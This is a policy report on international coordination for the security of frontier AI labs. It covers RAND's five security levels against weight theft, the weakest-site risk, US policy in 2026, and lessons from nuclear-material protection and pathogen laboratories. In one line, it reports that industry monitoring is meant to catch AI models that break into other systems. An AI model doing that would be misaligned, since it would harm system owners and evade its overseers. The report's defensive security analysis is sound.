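# International Coordination on the Security of Frontier AI Labs

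## What lab security means and why other countries' standards matter

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Lab security means the technical, physical and personnel measures that protect such a model, and the knowledge behind it, from theft and tampering. The United States currently leads this field, because its developers are at the frontier and other countries might have to match its standard. But these developers are multinational companies, with staff, data centres, investors or customers in several countries. When a developer puts a copy of its model in a foreign data centre, the safety of that copy depends on the host country's hiring rules and police. A thief needs only one copy, so a strict standard at home protects little if the same model is kept under a loose one abroad. International coordination on lab security is the attempt to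 bring other companies and governments up to a comparable standard, meaning one that gives about the same protection even where its rules differ.

### What a thief can take

The most obvious target is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains how much expense this spares a thief. Training takes data, engineering skill and a lot of computing power. It reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken. Running stolen weights takes only the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves, and the computing power to generate text, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief can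 also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model that is usable at once, while a stolen training method can be applied to every later model, but only if the thief has chips, data and engineers. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole this technique before it was published would have gained no working model, but could have made every language model it trained from then on far more usable. A criminal gang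 will therefore probably prefer weights, while a state with large data centres may want the insights more.

Weights and insights also need different protection. Weights are on the order of terabytes, and a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers and monitor what leaves. An insight may fit into a few sentences. It sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can reveal it in a conversation at a party. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human channels: bribery, extortion, planted employees and careless talk. A developer could reasonably aim for strong protection of its weights and accept much weaker protection of its insights.

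Security abroad matters even if a company declines to store weights in countries it does not trust, because its researchers still travel, attend conferences and work from foreign offices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list strict rules on international travel at the higher levels of protection, and living quarters on site at the very top level. Few research companies would accept that today.

Guarding a model's weights makes sense only if the developer hasn't released them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so there is no point in securing particular copies, though the methods used to train the model may still be secret.

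### Five levels of protection

RAND's report also introduced the scale that most later discussion relies on. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They sorted attackers into five "operational capacities" by the people, time, money and access behind an operation, and listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. They estimated which attackers could carry out each one, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one to counter each capacity. Each level includes all the controls from the levels below it.

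| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper size of the operation | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; mandatory outside security reviews |
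| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

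The hardware limit at SL4 helps the defender because model weights are so large. In an example with invented figures, if a two-terabyte model sits on machines that physically cannot send out more than one megabyte a second, a full copy would take 23 days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit would not stop the theft of a training technique that can be described in an email.

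SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority a state gives to stealing the model. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run SL4-type operations more than a hundred times a year, while SL5-type operations are the handful that a government puts above everything else. RAND is accordingly more cautious about SL5, saying that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations it faces but that an SL5 system could only "plausibly" be claimed to do so.

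There are two reasons to be cautious about using this scale as an international standard. First, the experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two competent inspectors could therefore visit the same foreign site and disagree about whether it reaches SL4. Second, RAND offered its lists of controls as benchmarks for security teams and explicitly not as a compliance standard.

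The other reason is that the host government may itself be a threat. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state that steals in secret, but RAND warned that security will be much harder for a developer in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against organisations on their soil. Guards and encryption are of limited use against a government that can order the guards to stand aside. A foreign site may therefore have every control on the list and still offer less protection than an American one.

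### Where developers stand in 2026

The newest public estimate, in the spring 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, which is enough to protect against criminals and disgruntled employees but not against a state. This is one outsider's judgement, and companies publish too little for anyone to check it properly. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that it allows only approved programs to run on certain systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also reported that it limits outgoing bandwidth, though in the network rather than in hardware as SL4 requires.

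Then in March, a misconfigured content system at the same company revealed its unreleased Mythos Preview model, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview itself through an outside contractor's access. The essay does not indicate that the group copied the weights. None of these lapses involved exotic espionage, and the contractor case is a small version of the problem with foreign sites because the group got in through a partner.

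Attacks are also getting easier. According to the same essay, the time between the discovery of a software vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026, probably in part because AI models now write the attacks. RAND measured attackers by their staff and budget. If a small team with a good model can do what once took a hundred specialists, controls that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer meet it, and any agreement that specifies a fixed list of controls will soon be out of date.

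RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The most serious attempt since then comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists two main products, a draft technical standard and a roadmap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), released in March 2026 as version 0.1 of the standard, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The goal is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the acknowledgements do not amount to an endorsement.

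The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains "weight enclaves", which are even more isolated zones for the systems that handle the weights directly. Each enclave must sit in a single building and have a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth. Anything too large for that cap must travel on encrypted physical media. Staff fall into five tiers of sensitivity. Only the top tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, and they must work in pairs.

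Several features of the draft would cause trouble across borders:

- Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between enclaves against a state. If not, a developer may be unable to train one model across sites in different countries, or even across distant sites in the same one.
- They also leave open whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. For a site abroad, it is not obvious which government should do the vetting.
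- The draft builds on American documents, among them the intelligence community's rules for secure rooms and a control catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Another country would need equivalents of its own, and someone would have to judge whether they are equivalent.
- The company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility. That may do inside one firm. A foreign government has little reason to take it on trust.

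### Why the weakest site matters most

RAND noted in passing that a system can be secure in every other respect and still lose its weights because a less secure copy exists somewhere else. An invented example shows how much this matters. A developer keeps copies of one model at four sites. At three of them the chance of theft in a given year is 2%. The fourth, in a country with looser standards, has a chance of 20%. If the four risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy goes missing is one minus the chance that all four stay safe:

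1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80) ≈ 25%

Now suppose the developer has money for one improvement. Halving the risk at each of the three good sites, to 1%, would leave the total risk at about 22%, and even perfect security at those sites would leave it at 20%. Bringing the weak site up to the level of the others would reduce the total to about 8%.

These totals assume that the risks at the four sites are independent, which could make them too high or too low. If all four sites run the same flawed software, they will tend to be breached together, and the total risk is then between 20% and 25%, with the weak site still accounting for most of it. A determined thief who finds the fourth site newly hardened will try the other three, so 8% is probably too low an estimate of the risk after the fix. Neither correction changes the ranking of the options unless the thief shifts almost all effort to the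 other sites. Withdrawing the fourth copy would leave a risk of about 6%, slightly lower than fixing the site, but there would then be no copy of the model in that country. A host government that wants the data centre therefore has a reason to care about that possibility.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. They bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems, and a company that spends heavily while its rivals do not will fall behind. Another invented example illustrates the first reason. Suppose securing the fourth site costs $30 million a year and lowers the yearly risk of theft from 20% to 2%. A theft would cost the company $100 million and the world as a whole $1 billion. The company would not secure the site, because its expected saving is only $18 million a year (18% of $100 million), even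 though the expected saving for the world is $180 million, six times the cost.

The same incentives apply to countries. A country that hosts a poorly secured site gets the investment and jobs, but if someone steals the model and uses it for cyberattacks, most of the victims may live elsewhere. If the host required better security, it would have to pay for inspectors and might deter the next data centre, so it has little reason to act without outside pressure. Nevo's point about rivals also applies between states, because a government that imposes costly security on its own developers gives an advantage to countries that do not.

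*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out the opposing argument that developers already have strong commercial reasons to guard their intellectual property, along with the money and skill to do it, and that several have voluntarily published security frameworks. This seems right for theft that directly reduces a company's profits. It is much less convincing for theft by a state that uses the model quietly, or for the step from SL3 to SL4, where security starts to slow research. Mitch and colleagues themselves conclude that market incentives alone may not be enough, particularly against capable states.

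### What other governments would be matching

The leading state in AI needs a security standard of its own if it wants other countries to meet it. The United States is in a weaker position on this than its lead in AI would suggest.

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order lists protecting American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries" as a policy aim, but no section sets a level of protection that a lab must reach. Federal agencies must harden their own systems. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That access is subject to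 conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk. The order also rules out reading its provisions on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing.

It is hard for outsiders to know what came of this. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not released its AI framework, leaving unclear which models it covers and even whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies may not have seen the framework either, which would make it hard for them to align their rules with it.

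On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed a second voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed as developers, and NVIDIA signed as the chipmaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted four layers of control: internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check that monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The monitoring is meant to catch dangerous capabilities and models that break into other systems. None of the four layers, as reported, deals with people breaking in to steal the model. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it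 morally binding. Its structure would suit lab security quite well, since an outside auditor who already visits the company could also test how it guards its weights, but the signatories have not agreed to that.

NIST is preparing "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, but says organisations will not be required to use them. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, looked for an AI-specific security standard for data centres and found none. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adapting NIST's strictest existing controls in the meantime, and notes that outside classified settings, current standards rarely cover signals leaking from equipment. The draft SL5 standard, which is private, is the most specific of these documents.

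Binding American rules cover only part of lab security. A developer with a defence contract must protect the defence information it receives, and one that handles classified material must follow the rules for classified contractors. On their face, these duties cover the government's information and not the developer's own weights. In June 2026 the government also used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline, for 18 days according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). On September 18, members of Congress introduced a bill with mandatory provisions, the American AI Security Act, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). On November 30, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged Washington to stop treating the security of these labs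 as a private business decision.

A foreign government that asked today what security standard it had to match would get a research organisation's scale, a first draft and some promises. It could adopt SL3 or SL4 as its own rule, but would then be stricter on paper than the United States. Coordination would still be possible, since a government can attach conditions to exports that it does not impose at home, but such conditions are harder to defend.

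### Four questions for any regime

Mitch and colleagues looked for what makes security rules work by comparing American regimes that private organisations must follow, or choose to join. Their cases cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, contractors with classified information, defence contractors, cloud providers for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. Government runs most of them. The card industry wrote its own rules, and the grid has a mixture of the two. From these cases, which also served as material for their model regimes for AI, they drew four elements. Where one of the four was weak, fewer organisations complied and more gaps remained. Each element can serve as a question to put to an international arrangement:

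1. **Institutional capacity.** Does some body have the authority, money and expertise to run the regime?
2. **Requirements.** What exactly must the organisation do? A rule can prescribe particular controls, set a result to achieve, or scale with the risk.
3. **Verification.** Who checks, and how? Audits, inspections, test attacks and compulsory incident reports are the usual means.
4. **Enforcement.** What does an organisation lose if it fails? It may face a fine, or the loss of a licence, contract or certificate that it needs.

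Mitch and colleagues add that demands should be proportionate to an organisation's risk and capacity, and that those who must comply should have a say in designing them. They also warn against treating the cases as best practice, since each resulted from its own political bargain.

By this measure, current American arrangements for AI have some of the first element and little of the rest. The National Security Agency has the expertise to test models, but the order does not give it a mandate to inspect the labs that hold them. Requirements to protect weights are voluntary, the auditors in the September accord have a different job, and a company that lets its security weaken risks mainly its reputation and its own property.

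The cases behind the four elements are all domestic, which limits how far they apply to other countries. An American regulator can inspect and close an American reactor, but it has no right to enter a data centre in another country and cannot fine that country's government. Abroad, verification requires the host country's consent, and enforcement requires the leading state to be able to withhold something the host or the developer wants.

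## Nuclear material: a treaty, shared guidance and conditions set by suppliers

Governments have pressed one another since the 1970s to guard nuclear material properly. They worry most about separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20% uranium-235, because a thief could turn either into a bomb. As with model weights, the country that loses the material may not be the one that suffers. The United States, the leading supplier, exported an estimated 17,500 kilograms of HEU, so it had supplies it could withhold. Decades of treaties, guidance and export conditions have produced an internationally recognised standard, but almost no outsider has the right to check whether a country meets it.

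### Security and safeguards are separate systems

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology often confuse safeguards with nuclear security. Safeguards are meant to detect a government diverting its own civilian material to weapons. Under nuclear security, the government is responsible for protecting material and facilities from theft and sabotage.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna organisation affiliated with the United Nations, runs the safeguards, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). An inspection can confirm that all the material is in place,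 but not that the guards could stop a robbery. When American officials cited safeguards as a way of keeping track of exported material, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, replied in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) that safeguards are no substitute for physical security.

Lab security mostly corresponds to nuclear security, but a data centre abroad also raises the equivalent of nuclear diversion, in which the host government orders the guards aside and copies an American model. Stronger perimeter security would not prevent this. Nuclear safeguards would be a poor guide to detecting it, because they depend on accounting, in which inspectors compare the material a country has declared with the material they find. Copying a model leaves the original files in place, so a similar check would find nothing missing.

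### The Convention and its Amendment

The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, which governments adopted in 1979 and which took effect in 1987, is the only binding treaty on guarding nuclear material. Its text, published by the IAEA, sets levels of protection only for international shipments. These levels apply until a shipment reaches the receiving facility, and the Convention sets no standard for the facility itself, where the material may stay for decades. A member may not export nuclear material, or import it from a non-member, until it has received assurances that the shipment will be protected at the required level. Members must also make theft of nuclear material a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help to recover stolen material.

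According to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit), the governments that negotiated the Convention wanted physical protection to remain a domestic matter. The Convention therefore provides for no inspections. Members can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but they may opt out of that clause, as China, France, Russia and at least 14 others have done.

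After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments worried more about large-scale terrorism, and in July 2005 the members adopted an Amendment that extends the treaty to nuclear facilities and to civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport. The UK government's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009) contains the text, which requires each state to protect against theft and sabotage, search for missing material, pass the necessary laws and name an authority to enforce them. Each state must also apply twelve principles, which call for, among other things, licences, inspections, penalties and an authority independent of the bodies promoting nuclear power.

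Most of these obligations are qualified. States apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". They need not hand over information that would endanger their security, and responsibility for the whole system "rests entirely with that State". The inspectors the Amendment requires are therefore the state's own. The Amendment also excludes all military material. An AI treaty with the same exclusion would stop covering a lab once its government took it over for defence work.

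The Amendment took almost eleven years to enter into force. Two-thirds of the Convention's members had to ratify it, and that threshold rose as more countries joined, eventually reaching 102 of 152. The United States had pushed for the Amendment but was slow to ratify it. Reif (2015) recounts in *Obama Signs Nuclear Security Legislation* that the Senate approved it in 2008, but Congress also had to write the new offences into criminal law. That took until June 2015, largely because two leading senators disagreed over whether prosecutors should be able to seek the death penalty and wiretaps, a dispute unrelated to how nuclear material should be guarded.

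The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argued that this delay held others back, since many countries had indicated they were waiting for Washington. The dates support this only in part. By February 2015, 84 states had approved the Amendment without waiting. The United States ratified in July, and only a few countries followed that year. Then twelve ratified between February 10 and April 8, 2016, seven of them in the nine days up to April 1, when the last Nuclear Security Summit closed in Washington. In *Statement by National Security Advisor Susan E. Rice*, the White House thanked them for the "extraordinary measures" they had taken to finish in time. Judging by these dates, I think the summit deadline influenced governments more than the American example did.

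The Amendment took effect on May 8, 2016. Laos became its 132nd party in April 2023, and several more have joined since. NTI counts 163 members of the original Convention, so more than twenty countries may still be bound only by the older text. Roth suggested in *ICYMI* that the amended treaty could help states hold each other accountable, partly through its review conferences. The first conference met in 2022, and the IAEA has scheduled the second for April 2027.

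### Guidance that sorts material by type and quantity

The treaty does not describe what good protection of a facility looks like. For that, governments turn to a set of IAEA recommendations known by its document number, INFCIRC/225. The current version, Revision 5, is the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). It sorts material into three categories by type, quantity and enrichment. Category I, the strictest, starts at 2 kilograms of separated plutonium, or at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh HEU. The Convention also uses three categories, and its rules for storage during a shipment show how the protection builds up:

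| Category | Protection during storage on the way |
|---|---|
| III | An area with controlled access |
| II | Constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with few points of entry |
| I | All of the above, with access only for people whose trustworthiness someone has checked, and guards in close contact with response forces |

Fuel that has become intensely radioactive in a reactor may drop one category, presumably because it is so dangerous to carry away.

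RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they should stop, so the levels do not settle which models need SL3 and which need SL4. Sorting models into categories could answer that question, but the nuclear criteria do not carry over easily. Quantity matters for uranium because a few grams are not enough to build a bomb, whereas a thief needs only one copy of a model. Plutonium also stays dangerous for thousands of years, but a model that needs the strictest protection today may be weaker than freely downloadable models in two years, so someone would have to keep moving models between categories.

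The nuclear guidance changes slowly. Revision 4 dates from 1999 and Revision 5 from 2011, and the next revision is still under way. *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, by Bunn, Holgate and colleagues, points out that Revision 5 was the first to recommend protecting the digital systems used for security and safety. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) recommends that the main document define what protection should achieve and leave detailed methods to lower-level guides, which the IAEA can update faster. An AI standard would need this separation even more, because methods of attack now change so quickly.

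No state has to follow INFCIRC/225 as such. It becomes binding when a supplier writes it into a deal. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* reports that some bilateral agreements do this. American export rules similarly require recipient countries to provide protection "at least comparable" to Revision 5 of INFCIRC/225, according to the text reproduced on the legal website FindLaw. The United States thus holds its customers to an international text that they helped to write. A foreign parliament can probably accept that more easily than a copy of American rules, but no such text exists yet for AI labs.

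The IAEA also sends teams of foreign experts to assess a country's physical protection, but only when the government asks. NTI counts more than 100 of these advisory missions since 1996. France had one in 2011 and a follow-up in 2018 to review its response to the first team's recommendations. Only a third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities have asked for a mission in the past five years. Governments with serious weaknesses to hide are probably less likely to ask, so the worst-protected sites may well be among those that are never assessed.

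### What a supplier can demand

American law requires more of a customer than the original Convention does. Since 1978, the Atomic Energy Act has required every nuclear cooperation agreement to include a guarantee that the partner will keep American material, and any plutonium made from it, physically secure. The partner also needs American consent to pass the material on and American approval for any facility where it stores HEU or separated plutonium. Before each transfer, the foreign government confirms in writing that the agreement's terms will apply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues the export licences, makes them conditional on adequate protection.

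In 2011 the United States had 27 of these agreements, and all but three older ones contained a security clause. Most allowed the two sides to consult on whether protection was adequate, but GAO found that none gave the United States an explicit right to inspect it on site.

The agreements give the United States one strong remedy, which is to require a partner without nuclear weapons to return material and equipment if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards. Poor security does not trigger this power, and the United States had never used it. A supplier therefore has the most influence just before a shipment, when the customer still wants something, and much less over the life of the agreement, which is often 30 years.

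### What American teams found

Since 1974, teams from several American agencies have visited foreign sites that hold American material, with the host's permission. They compare what they see with INFCIRC/225. GAO reviewed the records of 55 visits from 1994 to 2010, about three a year:

| Result | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Site met the guidelines | 27 | 49% |
| Site did not meet them | 21 | 38% |
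| Unknown, because the team could not assess the site or the records were missing | 7 | 13% |

These are shares of visits, and some sites were visited more than once. The teams also gave priority to sites with large stocks of dangerous material and sites with known problems, which may have raised the failure rate. But GAO identified 12 facilities that had received Category I amounts of American HEU and that no team had ever visited. Even so, 21 failures in 48 visits with a known result is a bad record for partners who had all been expected to follow the guidelines.

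After 13 of the 21 failures, a team took at least five years to return. The agencies aimed to visit every country with Category I material once every five years, but GAO estimated that they had missed this goal for 21 countries and met it for two.

Washington had several ways of dealing with a failure, and all of them needed some cooperation from the host:

- **Advice.** One team recommended fences, sensors, cameras and vehicle barriers, and officials told GAO that the country had installed them. Elsewhere, a reactor's site supervisor objected that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation.
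- **Money.** The Department of Energy paid for upgrades at reactors in ten partner countries that had not met the guidelines. It expected rich countries to pay for their own. One country refused such help for nine years.
- **The next shipment.** In two cases since 2000, a country applied for American HEU and a team then got to visit the site. By 2011 fewer countries relied on American HEU, but requests for low-enriched uranium were rising, and the agencies had begun to give priority to visiting the countries that made them.
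- **Removal.** By 2011 the department had brought home more than 1,240 kilograms of HEU, including all the HEU in the country that had refused upgrades. Most of what America had exported was not eligible for return, usually because the United States had no approved way of dealing with that type of fuel.

Energy officials told GAO that the best evidence the visits worked was that nobody had stolen American material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when two rods of low-enriched fuel disappeared. GAO was not persuaded, because the United States did not know where much of its material was. In 1993, its agencies had verified the location of only 1,160 of the 17,500 kilograms of exported HEU. A lack of reported thefts would be even weaker evidence of security for an AI developer, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

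After the review, the agencies compiled an inventory of American HEU abroad and drew up a method for deciding which sites to visit first. But GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) still identified 11 key sites, holding a total of more than 3,500 kilograms of American HEU, that no team had visited in over 20 years.

### Four summits and their pledges

In April 2009, President Barack Obama announced a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He brought more than 50 other leaders into the effort through four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016. The summits produced joint statements, but the more specific promises were voluntary. A country could make a pledge about its own material, called a "house gift", or a joint pledge with other countries, called a "gift basket".

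More than 30 countries joined a joint pledge to run programmes against insider threats. NTI notes that insiders had a part in nearly every nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. In another joint pledge, more than 20 countries promised not to use highly enriched uranium (HEU) in new civilian facilities and to convert or close existing HEU reactors as soon as feasible. Two of them, Nigeria and Poland, have since got rid of all their HEU. The IAEA later published both pledges as official documents, which kept them open to other governments after the summits ended.

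The pledges carried no penalty, and governments did not always keep them. At Seoul in 2012 they promised to seek the Amendment's entry into force by 2014, but it did not take effect until 2016. The pledges put pressure on governments mainly because leaders would soon meet again and had reason to want progress to report. NTI lists twelve ratifications of the Amendment in about two months before and around the last summit, but six in all of 2017. Ministers have continued to meet, but only every four years, which puts less pressure on governments.

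In the American part of the four-year effort, removing nuclear material proved easier than upgrading security at buildings, according to GAO's figures. The Department of Energy aimed to remove or dispose of 1,201 kilograms of HEU and plutonium, and exceeded that target by more than 400 kilograms. It also planned security upgrades at 43 buildings but fell short by 11, partly because of political problems such as access to key sites. (These figures include work in Russia, which later sections discuss.) Removing material ends the need to inspect the site that held it. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps its weights at fewer sites has fewer foreign standards to worry about.

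### Why nobody inspects nuclear security

The usual objection to binding inspection is sovereignty, since governments regard the protection of nuclear sites as their own job. American and foreign officials told GAO that a host already has a strong interest in good security, because the material is on its territory, and that it may know of local threats from intelligence it cannot share. This argument is reasonable, but many of the hosts visited fell below the guidelines despite that interest. The same governments also accept safeguards inspectors, so sovereignty does not rule out foreign inspection in general.

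The objection is harder to answer because partners may demand to enter American sites if American teams gain a right to enter theirs. The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that such access could harm national security, and GAO accepted that the concern had merit. A leading state in AI would face the same demand and would have to decide whether to let foreign inspectors into its own labs.

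The other main reason is secrecy. A report on a site's weaknesses would help a thief, and the Amendment directs states to keep such information confidential. But this is mainly an argument against publishing what inspectors find. The advisory missions show that foreign experts can examine a site without making its security details public. NTI suggests that governments could also publish their regulations, security budgets and general judgements of performance, leaving out anything specific to a site. Inspections would still carry some risk, because each inspector would learn the site's weak points.

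The State Department was also concerned that American exporters would lose business if the United States demanded better access, but it gave GAO no evidence for this. The concern is plausible where customers can turn to a less demanding supplier, though it would matter little for a product that only one country can deliver.

The department also told GAO that hosts had granted every visit its teams requested, so a formal right was unnecessary. GAO answered that access depended on goodwill and might not last, and recommended that the government seek access rights in new and renewed agreements. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the State Department had still not acted on the recommendation in 2015 because it did not believe partners would agree. Yet a recently negotiated US arrangement with India already contained a stronger provision on access. Congress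 did not require such rights, and the agreements that came into force after the review do not include them.

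## Dangerous pathogens: many laboratories and no inspectorate

Dangerous pathogens resemble model weights more closely than uranium does, because microbes copy themselves. A thief who takes a drop from a vial can grow as much as they want, and the laboratory may notice nothing missing. Hospitals, vaccine makers and universities need the same organisms for ordinary work, and thousands of laboratories are equipped to handle them. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news offices and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though the suspect died before trial. Governments have since written many rules for laboratories that handle such pathogens, but no international body inspects these laboratories.

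### Four levels of containment

Laboratories around the world describe themselves by biosafety level, from BSL-1 to BSL-4. Biosafety means preventing accidents, such as an infected technician or a leak. Biosecurity means preventing theft, misuse and deliberate release. The levels measure biosafety:

| Level | Typical agents | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that do not make healthy adults ill | Good practice at an open bench |
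| BSL-2 | Causes of disease that is rarely serious and often treatable | Limited access; safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
| BSL-3 | Causes of serious or lethal disease, such as tuberculosis | A separate area with double doors, inward airflow and filtered exhaust |
| BSL-4 | Lethal, contagious agents with few or no treatments, such as Ebola | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets; treatment of all liquid waste |

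The pathogen only roughly determines the biosafety level a laboratory needs. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026) stress in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* that the right level also depends on the procedure, since growing a large culture is riskier than testing a blood sample.

RAND's security levels rank AI labs by the attackers they can stop, whereas biosafety levels reflect how much harm an escape could do. A BSL-4 laboratory is probably hard to steal from because it has locked doors and a small trained staff, but the label does not mean that anyone has vetted those staff or protected the computers that hold the inventory.

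The scale also has a gap just below the top level. Some laboratories call themselves "BSL-3+", meaning BSL-3 with extra precautions. They use this label for bird flu research, reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and experiments that make pathogens more transmissible. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* located 57 such laboratories, but found no international guidance on what the plus sign requires and little or no research showing that the extra measures are sufficient. Some of the riskiest research therefore takes place at a level that each laboratory defines for itself. AI developers could easily end up defining their own levels too if they advertised security "beyond SL3" without reaching SL4.

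### Nobody knows how many laboratories there are

King's College London gave these figures for the start of 2023:

| Region | BSL-4 in operation | BSL-4 planned or under construction | BSL-3+ in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 24 | 2 | 21 |
| North America | 12 | 3 | 18 |
| Asia | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Oceania | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Africa | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| South America | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 51 | 18 | 55 |

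The United States had the most, with 28 operating laboratories across the two categories. Australia had all four of Oceania's BSL-4 laboratories. India had two and planned four more, and five countries were planning their first. Over 60% of BSL-4 laboratories belong to government public health institutions, so the state that would enforce the rules often owns the laboratory.

A newer count by Muluneh and colleagues, cited by Garbuglia and colleagues, found 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries and 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries. Nearly half of the BSL-3 laboratories, about 1,660, are in the United States. The World Health Organization has reported only 43 BSL-4 laboratories. New construction explains some of the difference, and countries also define maximum containment differently, which may explain more of it. There is no complete international register to check the counts against.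 An AI regime could avoid this problem by requiring developers to declare their sites from the start, while there are still few sites.

### A ban on weapons and a duty to secure materials

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing, transferring or stockpiling biological weapons. It binds 189 countries but has no independent inspectors (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). It mainly covers what governments themselves do, so inspections under it would be closer to nuclear safeguards than to a check on locks and guards. They would also be harder than nuclear inspections, because a stock of bacteria can regrow within days, which makes accounting for material nearly useless, and because the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon.

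Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and created an international staff to visit some of them and investigate suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations ended without a protocol. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a country determined to cheat and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

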